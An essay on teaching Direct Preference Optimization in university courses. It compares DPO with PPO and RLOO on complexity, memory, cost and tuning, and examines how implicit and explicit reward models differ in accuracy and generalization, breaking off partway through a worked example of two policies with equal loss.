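Nobody seems to have measured what students learn from DPO assignments, so we can only judge the assignments by what they make students do. By that standard, the CS336 version is very good practice with log-probabilities. Students have to know which tokens count and which terms cancel, and the unit test can expose errors that a falling training loss might hide. They may not practice masking, because the shortcut lets them avoid it, but anyone who processes several pairs at once has to deal with it.

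The derivation is short enough for a homework problem and uses little beyond logarithms and the definition of KL divergence, but Stanford's staff don't assign it. They state the formula for the reward, explain in a sentence that Z(x) cancels, and ask for code. Students could pass the test by copying the loss into PyTorch, so an instructor who wants them to understand where the loss comes from would have to add a written question.

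Reading preference data is a small part of the work, though six pairs are enough to show that a label can be debatable. Evaluation gets far more attention, with 32 of the handout's 61 points for running the four benchmarks before and after SFT, compared with 8 for everything to do with DPO. In those rounds students read ten failures on each benchmark, and for AlpacaEval and SimpleSafetyTests they consider at least once whether the judge was wrong. After DPO they only have to report scores and observations in a few sentences. It seems a pity that a student could finish without reading any responses from the model they just trained.

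The cilantro homework from National Taiwan University is much smaller and has nearly the opposite strengths. Claude 4.5 Sonnet generated the 500 training examples, each with one answer in favor of cilantro on a certain food and one against. Students list the foods that their professor, Hung-yi Lee, likes, and this list determines which answer in each pair counts as chosen. The supplied code trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model frozen, so a run takes two or three minutes on a free GPU, which makes repeated experiments practical. Students compare one pass over the data with three, 50 pairs with 500, and different shares of liked foods, reloading the original model each time. They also answer a question about the loss at the start of training and what it means.

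The share of liked foods is the most interesting setting. If the professor likes all ten, the chosen answer always favors cilantro, and the model can lower its loss by recommending cilantro with everything. If he likes five, that habit helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half, so the model has to take the food into account. Students compare 50 pairs with 500 only when he likes all ten, so they can learn how much data it takes to make a model favor cilantro, but not how much it takes to teach it one person's tastes.

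These experiments let students change the preferences and see what happens to the answers. CS336 students don't get this comparison because they are required to train with DPO only once, on labels that other people chose. But the Taiwanese students can complete all five runs without knowing how the code computes a log-probability.

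## Why instructors choose DPO

Few instructors explain in writing why they assign DPO. Stanford's CS336 staff come closest in an optional handout, where they write that RLHF "has many moving parts" and that others have reportedly struggled to reproduce OpenAI's success with it. They attribute DPO's popularity to "its simplicity and effectiveness" and ask students to implement it. Lambert (2024) made a similar case to CS224N students in *Life after DPO*. He listed "Extremely simple to implement" first among DPO's characteristics and compatibility with existing software for training on many GPUs second.

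DPO's convenience is a reason to use it, but a convenient method isn't always the best one to learn from. A student may need to work through a step to understand the method, even if a company could skip it. Instructors still care whether DPO is simpler, cheaper and more stable, because they have small budgets and perhaps two weeks for the topic.

### Counting the parts

After SFT, DPO takes one training run, while the two-stage pipeline takes two because it trains the reward model separately. In the second run, PPO trains two of its four networks, the policy and the value network. RLOO has no value network and trains only the policy.

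The number of settings differs even more. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization pipeline with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained DPO models on the same preference data for comparison. They list five settings for DPO, compared with four for the reward model and 14 for PPO.

| | DPO | RLOO | PPO |
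|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs after SFT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Networks in memory while the policy trains | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Networks trained in total | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New responses during training? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Settings, including the reward model's | 5 | about 15 | 18 |

The RLOO figure is an estimate based on PPO's settings, leaving out the four that involve the value network and adding one for the number of responses per prompt.

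Counting settings exaggerates the difference, because several of PPO's settings have standard values that people rarely change. The count also depends on who writes the list. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) lists six settings for DPO (excluding β), 11 for PPO and 15 for GRPO. GRPO is supposed to be simpler than PPO, but its list is longer here because this version has extra weights and a length penalty. DPO still has the shortest list in both papers, and it is the only one of these methods that doesn't need code for generating responses during training.

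### Memory for a half-billion-parameter model

Students at UNC Charlotte and in Stanford's CS224R use models with about half a billion parameters. Training with the Adam optimizer commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. A frozen network needs only the weights, at 2 bytes each. A model of this size therefore takes about 8 GB if it is being trained and 1 GB if it is frozen.

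| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with cached reference scores | Policy | None | 8 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 9 GB |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference, reward | 10 GB |
| PPO with a full-size value network | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 18 GB |

These totals are calculated rather than measured. They leave out activations (the intermediate results kept for computing gradients) and the memory for generating responses, which only RLOO and PPO need. Training a reward model of the same size takes another 8 GB, but this happens in a separate, earlier run, so it adds time without raising peak memory use.

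Almost all of PPO's extra memory goes to the value network, or critic. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes RLOO's lower memory use to its lack of a critic. On a 16 GB GPU, DPO and RLOO might both fit if the responses were short, but PPO would not. An instructor who rejects reinforcement learning because of memory is therefore objecting specifically to PPO, since RLOO needs only about 1 GB more than DPO, plus the memory needed for generation.

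The first row is possible because the reference model never changes, so a program can compute the model's log-probabilities for the whole data set once, save them and unload the model. Under the assumptions here, this saves 1 GB out of 9, because the trained network takes eight times as much memory as the frozen one. In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert estimates that it cuts peak memory by 50%, which would be right if only the weights counted.

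Larger models make full training difficult with any of these methods. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, calculates that the weights of PPO's four networks take about 56 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, before gradients or optimizer data. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the totals would be 126 GB for DPO, 140 GB for RLOO and 252 GB for PPO. CS336 students can train an 8-billion-parameter policy on one 80 GB GPU only because they store its weights in 2 bytes each and use an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two. The policy then takes about 48 GB, assuming gradients and optimizer data are also stored in 2-byte format.

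### Time and money

Courses publish few cost figures, and little of what they publish concerns DPO itself. Stanford's CS336 staff estimate that the SFT step takes 24 hours on an NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU, which comes to $72 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. They give no estimate for DPO. Evaluation is also demanding, since the 70-billion-parameter judge needs two GPUs with more than 80 GB of memory each. Students would pay for SFT and evaluation whichever preference method they used.

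At Ohio State, each student gets $250 in credits for Tinker, a hosted training service from Thinking Machines Lab. The project requires SFT, DPO, evaluation and at least one extension, and *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* describes the credits as "more than enough". The suggested extensions include a comparison with PPO, which comes with no extra credits, so the staff apparently don't consider reinforcement learning too expensive. Students may also run extensions on OSC, presumably the Ohio Supercomputer Center, so the credits needn't cover everything.

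At the other extreme, the cilantro homework in Taiwan runs in a few minutes on a free GPU. The size of the model and data set affects how much compute an assignment needs at least as much as the choice of algorithm does.

DPO is faster than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. Huang and colleagues trained DPO for one pass over 92,858 pairs, or about 186,000 responses. Their PPO runs used a million responses, all generated by the policy, and went over each batch four times. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since they didn't look for the shortest PPO run that would have matched DPO.

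In *Life after DPO*, Lambert called generation "very slow" without specialized software such as vLLM. This is a weaker reason to choose DPO now that students know the software. CS336 staff recommend vLLM for benchmarks, and anyone who has done the required GRPO assignment has already generated responses during training.

### Getting PPO to work

When DPO appeared, PPO had a bad reputation that was partly deserved. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the basic algorithm was unstable and that policies collapsed into fixed patterns of text. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, lists 11 tricks for keeping PPO stable. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes running PPO three times with the final settings and keeping the best model, which would triple the compute a student needs.

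Huang and colleagues give the most useful account of what can go wrong, in 25 numbered details. Only six of these are about PPO training itself. Ten are about the reward model and six about the data, and the other three concern dropout, software and SFT. Some are the kind of thing that could cost a student a weekend:

- **Dropout.** Many networks randomly switch off some of their units during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token a different probability each time, so PPO detects a change in the policy before any update has happened.
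- **Responses that never end.** The reward model learns to score a response only at its final end-of-text token. If a response has no such token, its score is meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave these responses a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged rambling.
- **The value network's starting point.** They started it as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had done. Lambert warns in *Lecture 4* that poor early predictions from this network can make the start of training chaotic.
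- **Padding.** Programs fill up short responses with padding tokens, and many people use the end-of-text token for this. The program then ignores the real end-of-text tokens along with the padding, and the model never learns to stop.

The padding mistake happens during SFT, so it would damage the starting model for DPO as much as for PPO. Dropout would also distort DPO's log-probabilities. Some of the difficulty attributed to PPO comes from training language models in general, so students using DPO face it too.

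PPO has many more places than DPO where an error can go unnoticed. Lambert breaks its training loop into nine steps and lists five common bugs that let a program run normally while the model learns the wrong thing. One is putting the reward on the wrong token. Another is treating old log-probabilities as the policy's current ones, so the policy never seems to change and clipping never starts. Of the five, only training on padding would clearly cause trouble in DPO. Including the prompt, another bug on the list, does no harm in DPO because the prompt cancels out.

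When the implementation details were right, PPO needed less tuning than its reputation suggests. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO, without searching for a better one, and ran each model size with four random seeds. Summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted very far from the SFT model and reached higher rewards than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Students mostly use models of about that size or smaller, so a student with an unlucky seed could have followed every instruction, seen the reward rise and still ended up with a broken model.

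### Getting DPO to work

DPO also took a while to get right. Zephyr-Beta came out five months after the DPO paper, once its developers had found what Lambert calls "weird low learning rates" of about 0.0000005. CS336 staff used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT. A student who reused that rate for DPO would be making a mistake that experienced researchers apparently took months to correct.

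In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO's settings affect its results. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and evaluated them on 11 benchmarks. They report chat quality partly as an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

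At 4 billion parameters, the best combination was about 295 points above the worst, which means it would win roughly 84.5% of direct comparisons. It was only 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst combination was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times in three. A student who chose the worst settings might reasonably conclude that preference training makes models worse.

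Validation loss was a poor guide to good settings. It correlated with benchmark results at only 0.10 to 0.18, and at 0.6 billion parameters the run with the lowest loss had the worst chat performance. Settings also transferred badly. On the benchmarks overall, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine that Mahadik and colleagues compared at 4 billion. When they switched to another preference data set, the same thing happened at 8 and 14 billion. An instructor who replaces last year's model with a newer one can't assume that last year's settings will still work.

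β is also harder to interpret than textbooks suggest. The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, so changing β changes the size of each update as well as the pull toward the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy moves little when β is very small, moves most at an intermediate value, and then moves less again. A student who expects a smaller β always to mean more drift could get a confusing plot from correct code. Optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale gradients, which should weaken the effect.

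Researchers deal with all this by searching. The search in *Pre-DPO* (2025) covered seven values of β and then four learning rates for each of the two best, a total of 15 runs for one model and data set. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, point out that such searches can be impractical for ordinary users. They are certainly impractical for a class of 100 students. Mahadik and colleagues found that after about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. A student could therefore try four settings for 30% of a run each and then finish only the most promising one, using the compute of about 1.9 full runs.

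The choice of hyperparameters may matter less in small exercises. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing the learning rate or β made only modest differences. The task was to decide whether two texts were paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. Questions with one short, clearly correct answer are much easier to get right than open-ended chat, and Yale's text classification homework is probably closer to that kind of question. Mahadik and colleagues also used one random seed per combination of settings, so chance may account for some of the differences they found.

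When two language models judged the chat responses, their rankings of the settings agreed closely at every model size except the smallest, 0.6 billion parameters, where the correlation was −0.27. If students train a model this small and compare settings using a larger model as the judge, the result may depend mostly on which judge they use.

DPO seems easier to get working than PPO, but calling it "stable" is too generous if that means reasonable-looking settings will give a reasonable result. Both methods can leave a model worse than it was after SFT. If that happens with DPO and the code passes its tests, the student has two obvious settings to check and can rerun quickly. With PPO, the cause could also be the reward model, the value network, the generation code or the seed.

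### How the gap has narrowed

Much of the case for DPO dates from a time when the alternative was PPO with every parameter trainable. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) questioned whether language models need PPO's machinery at all. In the original experiments on simulated robots, removing PPO's clipping had badly hurt performance. When Ahmadian and colleagues removed it for a language model, the reward curve hardly changed. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

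"Back to Basics" argues that large, destabilizing updates are less likely with a language model than with a robot. A robot's policy starts out random, while a language model has already been through pretraining and SFT and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The paper also argues that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary when the reward model scores only whole responses. RLOO drops both the token-level treatment and the value network. It also beat PPO and DPO in the paper's tests, although the paper was advocating RLOO. The core of RLOO is now a few lines of code in Lambert's lecture, about as short as the DPO loss, but RLOO still needs a reward model and a program that generates responses.

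Low-rank adapters have cut memory use even more. They freeze the original network and train small added matrices. If these amount to 1% of a half-billion-parameter model, they take about 0.08 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The reference model is the same network with the adapters switched off. By this arithmetic, DPO would need about 1.1 GB, RLOO 2.1 GB and PPO 3.2 GB, again excluding activations and generation. PPO still needs about three times as much memory as DPO, but a free GPU could hold any of them.

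Adapters were already common in 2023. The experiments in *Efficient RLHF* (2023) used them for both the policy and the value network, and left out full PPO training "due to its extreme cost". Adapters may also help with stability. In the alignment tax experiments, PPO models collapsed before reaching their best performance when all their weights were trained, but trained well with adapters.

Hosted services remove most of the remaining hardware problem. Ohio State students run their programs on a laptop while Tinker, which always uses low-rank adapters, does the heavy computation on remote GPUs. They pay by the token, at prices that depend on the model and training method, so a long reinforcement learning run still uses more of their credits, but they don't have to fit four networks onto a GPU themselves. Memory alone could rule out the two-stage pipeline for a course in 2023, but for a small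 model in 2026, the stronger objection is the time students need to write and debug it.

### DPO in recent models

Instructors can also argue that DPO is what developers actually use. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert gives four examples from the second half of 2025:

- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM 3, from Hugging Face, used DPO after SFT, on responses that included written-out reasoning.
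- NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related method in one offline stage. A reward model scored the data.
- Liquid AI's LFM2 used a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of responses, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

DPO was still in use about two and a half years after publication, usually as one stage among several and often in a modified form. The length adjustment may well be worth adopting in class, since Ahrabian and colleagues found that their length-normalized version was less sensitive to settings and produced shorter responses. The Nemotron example suggests that DPO has not made reward models obsolete, because the developers used one to prepare the data.

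Some homework also looks more realistic when compared with the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. In both projects, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The larger model's response counted as better by default, so nobody had to compare the two. UNC Charlotte's rule that the Spanish answer is always preferred is a cruder shortcut of the same kind.

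Lambert concludes that DPO leads to a "good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks most large labs have enough engineers to use methods with a higher ceiling. He worked on Olmo 3 himself, so his criticism applies to his own work too. He also expects the success of reasoning models, which developers train mainly with reinforcement learning, to draw preference training back toward it. His examples are about a year old, and the most secretive companies may use DPO more or less than he supposes. Still, the examples support teaching DPO as a current technique, especially to students who will work with open models and small budgets, though they give much weaker support for teaching it as the only one.

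### Simplicity as a teaching argument

Lambert also makes something close to a teaching argument in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. He recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on synthetic preferences because it is simple to implement and performs well. Lambert has a lot of experience, but neither he nor the handouts from Stanford and Ohio State report any test of what students learn. To find out, an instructor would have to give two similar groups of students different assignments and then ask both the same questions, such as why a policy's reward can rise while its responses get worse.

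Without such a test, the argument depends on what each removed part would have taught. Cognitive load theory, a standard idea in educational psychology, holds that beginners learn less when they have to keep track of too many new things at once. That is a good reason to remove distractions, but an instructor still has to decide what counts as one. PPO's clipping and value network are good candidates because Ahmadian and colleagues got good results without them, and a student can understand learning from preferences without knowing how to initialize a value network.

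The reward model and sampling are harder to call distractions. The reward model turns human judgments into something an optimizer can maximize, and sampling lets students see what the policy does when it is trained to get a higher score. DPO removes both, along with clipping and the value network, so its simplicity doesn't show that it removes the right parts. RLOO removes only clipping and the value network, and would be the more natural choice if those were the main obstacle.

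DPO is also easier to code than to understand. Lambert says people often miss that it fits a reward model, and advises studying the derivation for this reason. The CS336 staff evidently saw this problem, because they explain reward models, policies, PPO and the KL penalty before they present the loss. Their students read about the whole pipeline before implementing DPO, which avoids most of it.

The best practical argument for DPO may be that it lets students run more experiments. A student who can finish a run in minutes can change the labels, the amount of data or β and see what happens, as the cilantro homework requires. A student who needs two weeks to get PPO running may have time for only one result. DPO loses this advantage if students train once with the recommended settings and hand in the scores.

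Students in Stanford's CS224R implement DPO, a reward model and RLOO with a half-billion-parameter model, but this is the main project of a course on reinforcement learning. A general language-model course may have only one assignment for everything that happens after pretraining. In such a course, an instructor who adds a reward model will probably have to supply some of the code or drop something else.

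## The reward model that students do not train

Of the parts that DPO removes, the reward model is probably the easiest to put back. Students can train it on the same preference pairs with almost the same loss, without generating any text. Whether it is worth their time depends on how they use it afterwards and whether a DPO model already provides the same thing.

### Building and checking a reward model

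To build a reward model, students replace a language model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a single row of numbers, u. The reward is the product of this row and the hidden representation h, the list of numbers that the rest of the network produces at the end of the response:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and hidden representations of 1,000 numbers, replacing its last layer with a single row that outputs the reward shrinks that layer from 100 million numbers to 1,000. The new row is usually random at first, so the model initially ranks pairs at about chance. The rest of the network already represents a good deal of what a text means, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, mention reward models that performed competitively even though the rest of the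 network was frozen during their training.

The first check is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A perfect result is rarely possible because annotators disagree. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on older human-labeled test sets at 60% to 70% for this reason. That ceiling must be rough, since several models in the paper average about 75% over four such sets. Still, a student who gets 65% may have a decent reward model and noisy labels. For the main part of the benchmark, Lambert and colleagues chose pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in one of two programs.

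Accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes, so students also need to read responses next to their scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it still scores 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scores 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of beating the correct one. The reward model seems to reward length as well as quality.

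Liu and colleagues tested this systematically. They had GPT-4o write short, long, and long-with-formatting versions of correct and incorrect answers, then compared every correct version with every incorrect one. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of the time scored the correct answer higher only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Students could run a small version of this test by asking a chatbot to pad a dozen rejected responses and then scoring them again. They could also score a few hundred responses and read the ten highest and ten lowest.

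Even high accuracy on a good benchmark may not predict how useful a reward model is for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In response to such problems, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test in *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower. They found that its scores correlate highly with later performance. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues showed in earlier work that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make reinforcement learning very slow if it gives all responses nearly the same score.

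Lambert's textbook describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". Students see what he means when a padded wrong answer gets the highest reward score in their own list, before any policy starts to optimize that score.

### What a score means

The loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model scores two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question 7 and 6. Subtracting 5 from both tax scores would change neither the loss nor any predicted preference, so the pairs contain no evidence that the tax answers are better than the cooking answers. Score differences are meaningful only within a prompt, because each prompt's zero point is arbitrary.

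This affects how people can reuse a reward model. Razin and colleagues list several uses besides reinforcement learning, including filtering data, labeling new pairs for methods such as DPO, and choosing among a deployed model's responses. The simplest way to choose is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The arbitrary zero point is harmless here because all n responses answer the same prompt. A filter with one cutoff for all prompts is riskier. A cutoff of 5 would keep both tax answers and throw out both cooking answers, so it is safer to keep the best response to each prompt.

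The zero point also cancels in RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. It matters again when somebody sets a score by hand. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to responses that never ended. That score is a mild penalty if ordinary responses score around 0, a harsh one if they score around 6, and a reward for never ending if they score around −4.

Best-of-n selection is harder than pairwise accuracy suggests, since one wrong comparison can rule out the best response. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* by giving reward models four responses to each prompt, only one of which matched the style the prompt called for. The strongest conventional reward model picked the better response in 70% of pairs but ranked the right response first only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

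### Reading a reward from a DPO model

One could object that DPO students train a reward model anyway. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that DPO "does not make reward modeling disappear completely" because the ratio between the policy and the reference model acts as a reward model. The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Students who wrote the DPO loss already have all the code they need to compute this reward. If they only want to rank responses to the same prompt, they can leave out β.

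The implicit reward also shows that the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. In the earlier example with β = 1, responses A and B had true rewards of 1 and 2. The best policy gives them implicit rewards of −0.30 and 0.70. This preserves the gap of 1, but the original level can't be recovered, because true rewards of 11 and 12 would have led to the same policy and implicit rewards.

Lambert and colleagues ranked DPO models and conventional reward models on one leaderboard in 2024, showing that implicit rewards can be scored like any others. Tülu 2 70B, a DPO model, scored 97.5% on ordinary chat pairs, and a conventional reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.9%. On the older human-labeled test sets, however, the DPO model averaged 52.8% and the conventional one 75.3%. The two also had different base models and training data, so finding out how much of the gap is due to DPO requires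 training both types on the same pairs.

### Explicit and implicit rewards from the same data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO models, using three instruction-tuned models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on one of three preference data sets, then tested them on new pairs from the same data set and on five other data sets. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

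On new pairs from the same data set, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, practically a tie. On the other data sets, it was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. Lin and colleagues also tried changing only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the model that wrote the responses, and the explicit model did better both times. The second change is especially relevant to training because a policy's responses change as it learns.

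Even a difference of 3% had a visible effect when Lin and colleagues used the rewards to label data for more training. A 2-billion-parameter model wrote new responses, one of the two rewards ranked them, and the model trained on the result with DPO. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Some students already hear about these findings in lectures. Zhang's course slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, list Lin and colleagues' paper alongside the original DPO paper.

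Razin and colleagues looked for the cause. Their two types of reward model start from the same network, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and differ only in how they calculate the reward. When an explicit reward model trains on a pair, u moves toward the hidden representation of the chosen response and away from that of the rejected one. This also raises the reward for other responses whose representations are similar to that of the chosen one, even if they use completely different words.

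An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, which must add up to 1 at each position. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word, other words must become less probable, possibly including "Certainly". A response that means the same as the chosen one can therefore lose reward. Razin and colleagues derived this for networks whose hidden representations stay fixed. For single-token responses, they also proved that the implicit reward never exceeds 50% accuracy on tokens missing from the training data, whereas an explicit reward model can.

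Real networks don't meet these assumptions, so they tested the idea with all parameters trainable. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained four small models to prefer agreement, and then paraphrased the responses. Both types of reward ranked every original pair correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%, which means they nearly always ranked the paraphrased disagreement higher.

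Such a small set of responses is an extreme case. The results on ordinary data sets, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, are more mixed:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
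| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward is much better when the subject stays the same and the wording changes. But when the models were trained on chat and tested on math and code, the implicit reward was better by almost ten points. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain this result. It also complicates the conclusion of Lin and colleagues, who found explicit rewards better on nearly all unfamiliar data but tested mostly on chat and summaries.

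The two papers also disagree about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found a tie overall, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback, a data set that both used. Differences in models and training settings might explain this, especially since DPO is very sensitive to its settings. A class that repeats the comparison might get either result.

Other results favor the implicit reward too. In one experiment, models had to recognize whether a path visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, although the DPO models couldn't produce any correct paths. This counts against the idea that implicit rewards do worse because writing a good answer is harder than checking one. Liu and colleagues found that DPO models did better on RM-Bench than comparable conventional reward models.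 Many of the benchmark's wrong answers differ from the correct ones in small details, so sensitivity to individual tokens may help there.

More recent evidence points the other way again. Zhou and Li compared the reward model and the DPO model from the Tülu 3 project, which both have 8 billion parameters and share a base model. The reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the DPO model 55.4%. When choosing the best of four responses, they scored 39.3% and 31.1% respectively. The DPO model was therefore not far above guessing on either test. The two models may not have had the same training data, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

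The implicit reward is a real reward model, but usually a worse one for chat. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it is worse at everything.

### What each model is able to represent

These experiments leave open whether the gap would disappear with enough data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first consider the ideal case of unlimited pairs and perfect optimization. The answer then depends on whether the networks are flexible enough to represent the true reward and the best policy:

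- If the networks can represent both, DPO and the two-stage pipeline end up equally good.
- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, the pipeline is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better.
- If the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best policy, DPO is at least as good and sometimes better.
- If the networks can represent neither, either method may win.

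They tested this with GPT-2 Large by freezing parts of the networks. When the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen, reinforcement learning beat a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples. DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was frozen except for its last block and new output layer. Students comparing the two methods could therefore get either result depending on which parts they froze, and freezing most of the reward model to save memory would favor DPO.

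*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of how a restricted policy can fail. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable number, α, and can produce only implicit rewards of approximately α, −α and 0. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes α positive because the first response is better. This ranks the second response last, even though it has the highest true reward. A reward model that can give each response its own score would not have this problem.

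Shi and colleagues then turn to limited data, which is closer to a student's situation. A reward model can score a response once it is complete, but a policy has to choose well at every token, so it must learn how each possible next token affects the reward of the finished response. This is more complicated to learn than the reward, even when the reward is simple.

In their mathematical example, each response has d features and the reward depends mainly on k of them. With n pairs, the error of the explicit reward shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, and DPO's in proportion to d / n. For 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log d is about 345, so the explicit reward would need roughly a third as much data if the unknown constants were equal. This result relies on a method for finding the few relevant features that is generally too slow to run. The faster method they analyze has a weaker guarantee,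 which is no better than DPO's when there is a lot of data. Ordinary reward model training uses neither method.

Their experiment is more useful for a course because it used ordinary training. They fitted GPT-2 Large to between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs about safety or general quality, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The explicit reward outperformed the implicit one as the number of pairs fell. Many homework assignments use data sets of this size or smaller, so the implicit reward may be at its weakest in class.

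### What DPO students can recover

Most of the checks in this section work on an implicit reward. Students can measure its accuracy on held-out pairs, pad rejected responses to see if length raises the score, and read the responses it ranks highest. They can also sample several responses from the SFT model and use the implicit reward for best-of-n selection. An instructor could add any of these to an existing DPO homework without another training run. The paraphrase test seems the best first choice, because it takes a few dozen rewritten responses and can expose a serious error that held-out accuracy would miss.

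The implicit reward has one advantage for this kind of inspection. It is a sum over tokens, so students can see how much each token added or subtracted, while a standard reward model gives them only one number for the whole response. Students should remember that the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, not how likely the policy is to write a response, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes.

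A DPO model's implicit reward can't provide an independent measure of its progress. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this reward equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative. Averaged over the reference model's responses, it is never positive. The trained policy therefore always scores at least as high as the model it started from, even if training has made its responses much worse. Students need a score from a source other than the policy to see the score rise while the responses get worse.

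A separate reward model also lets students find and fix errors before they affect a policy. If the model scores padded answers too high, students can add preference pairs that correct this and retrain the model. DPO trains the reward and the policy together, so by the time students can inspect the reward, the policy has already learned the same errors.

Students can't find out how explicit and implicit rewards differ without training both kinds of model. A student who has written the DPO loss can train an explicit reward model with a new output layer, a few changed lines and one more run on the same pairs. Training a policy against that reward model is much more work, because the policy has to generate its own responses during training.

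## What a fixed set of preference pairs leaves undetermined

The DPO loss for a preference pair involves only the chosen and rejected responses. A language model also gives probability to a vast number of other responses, and the loss has no term for any of them. Their probabilities still change during training, because they depend on the same parameters and all the probabilities must add up to 1.

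### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The data set contains one pair, in which an annotator preferred A to B. Nobody has judged C. The table compares the reference model with two policies, P and Q, for β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.10 |
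| Policy Q | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.43 |

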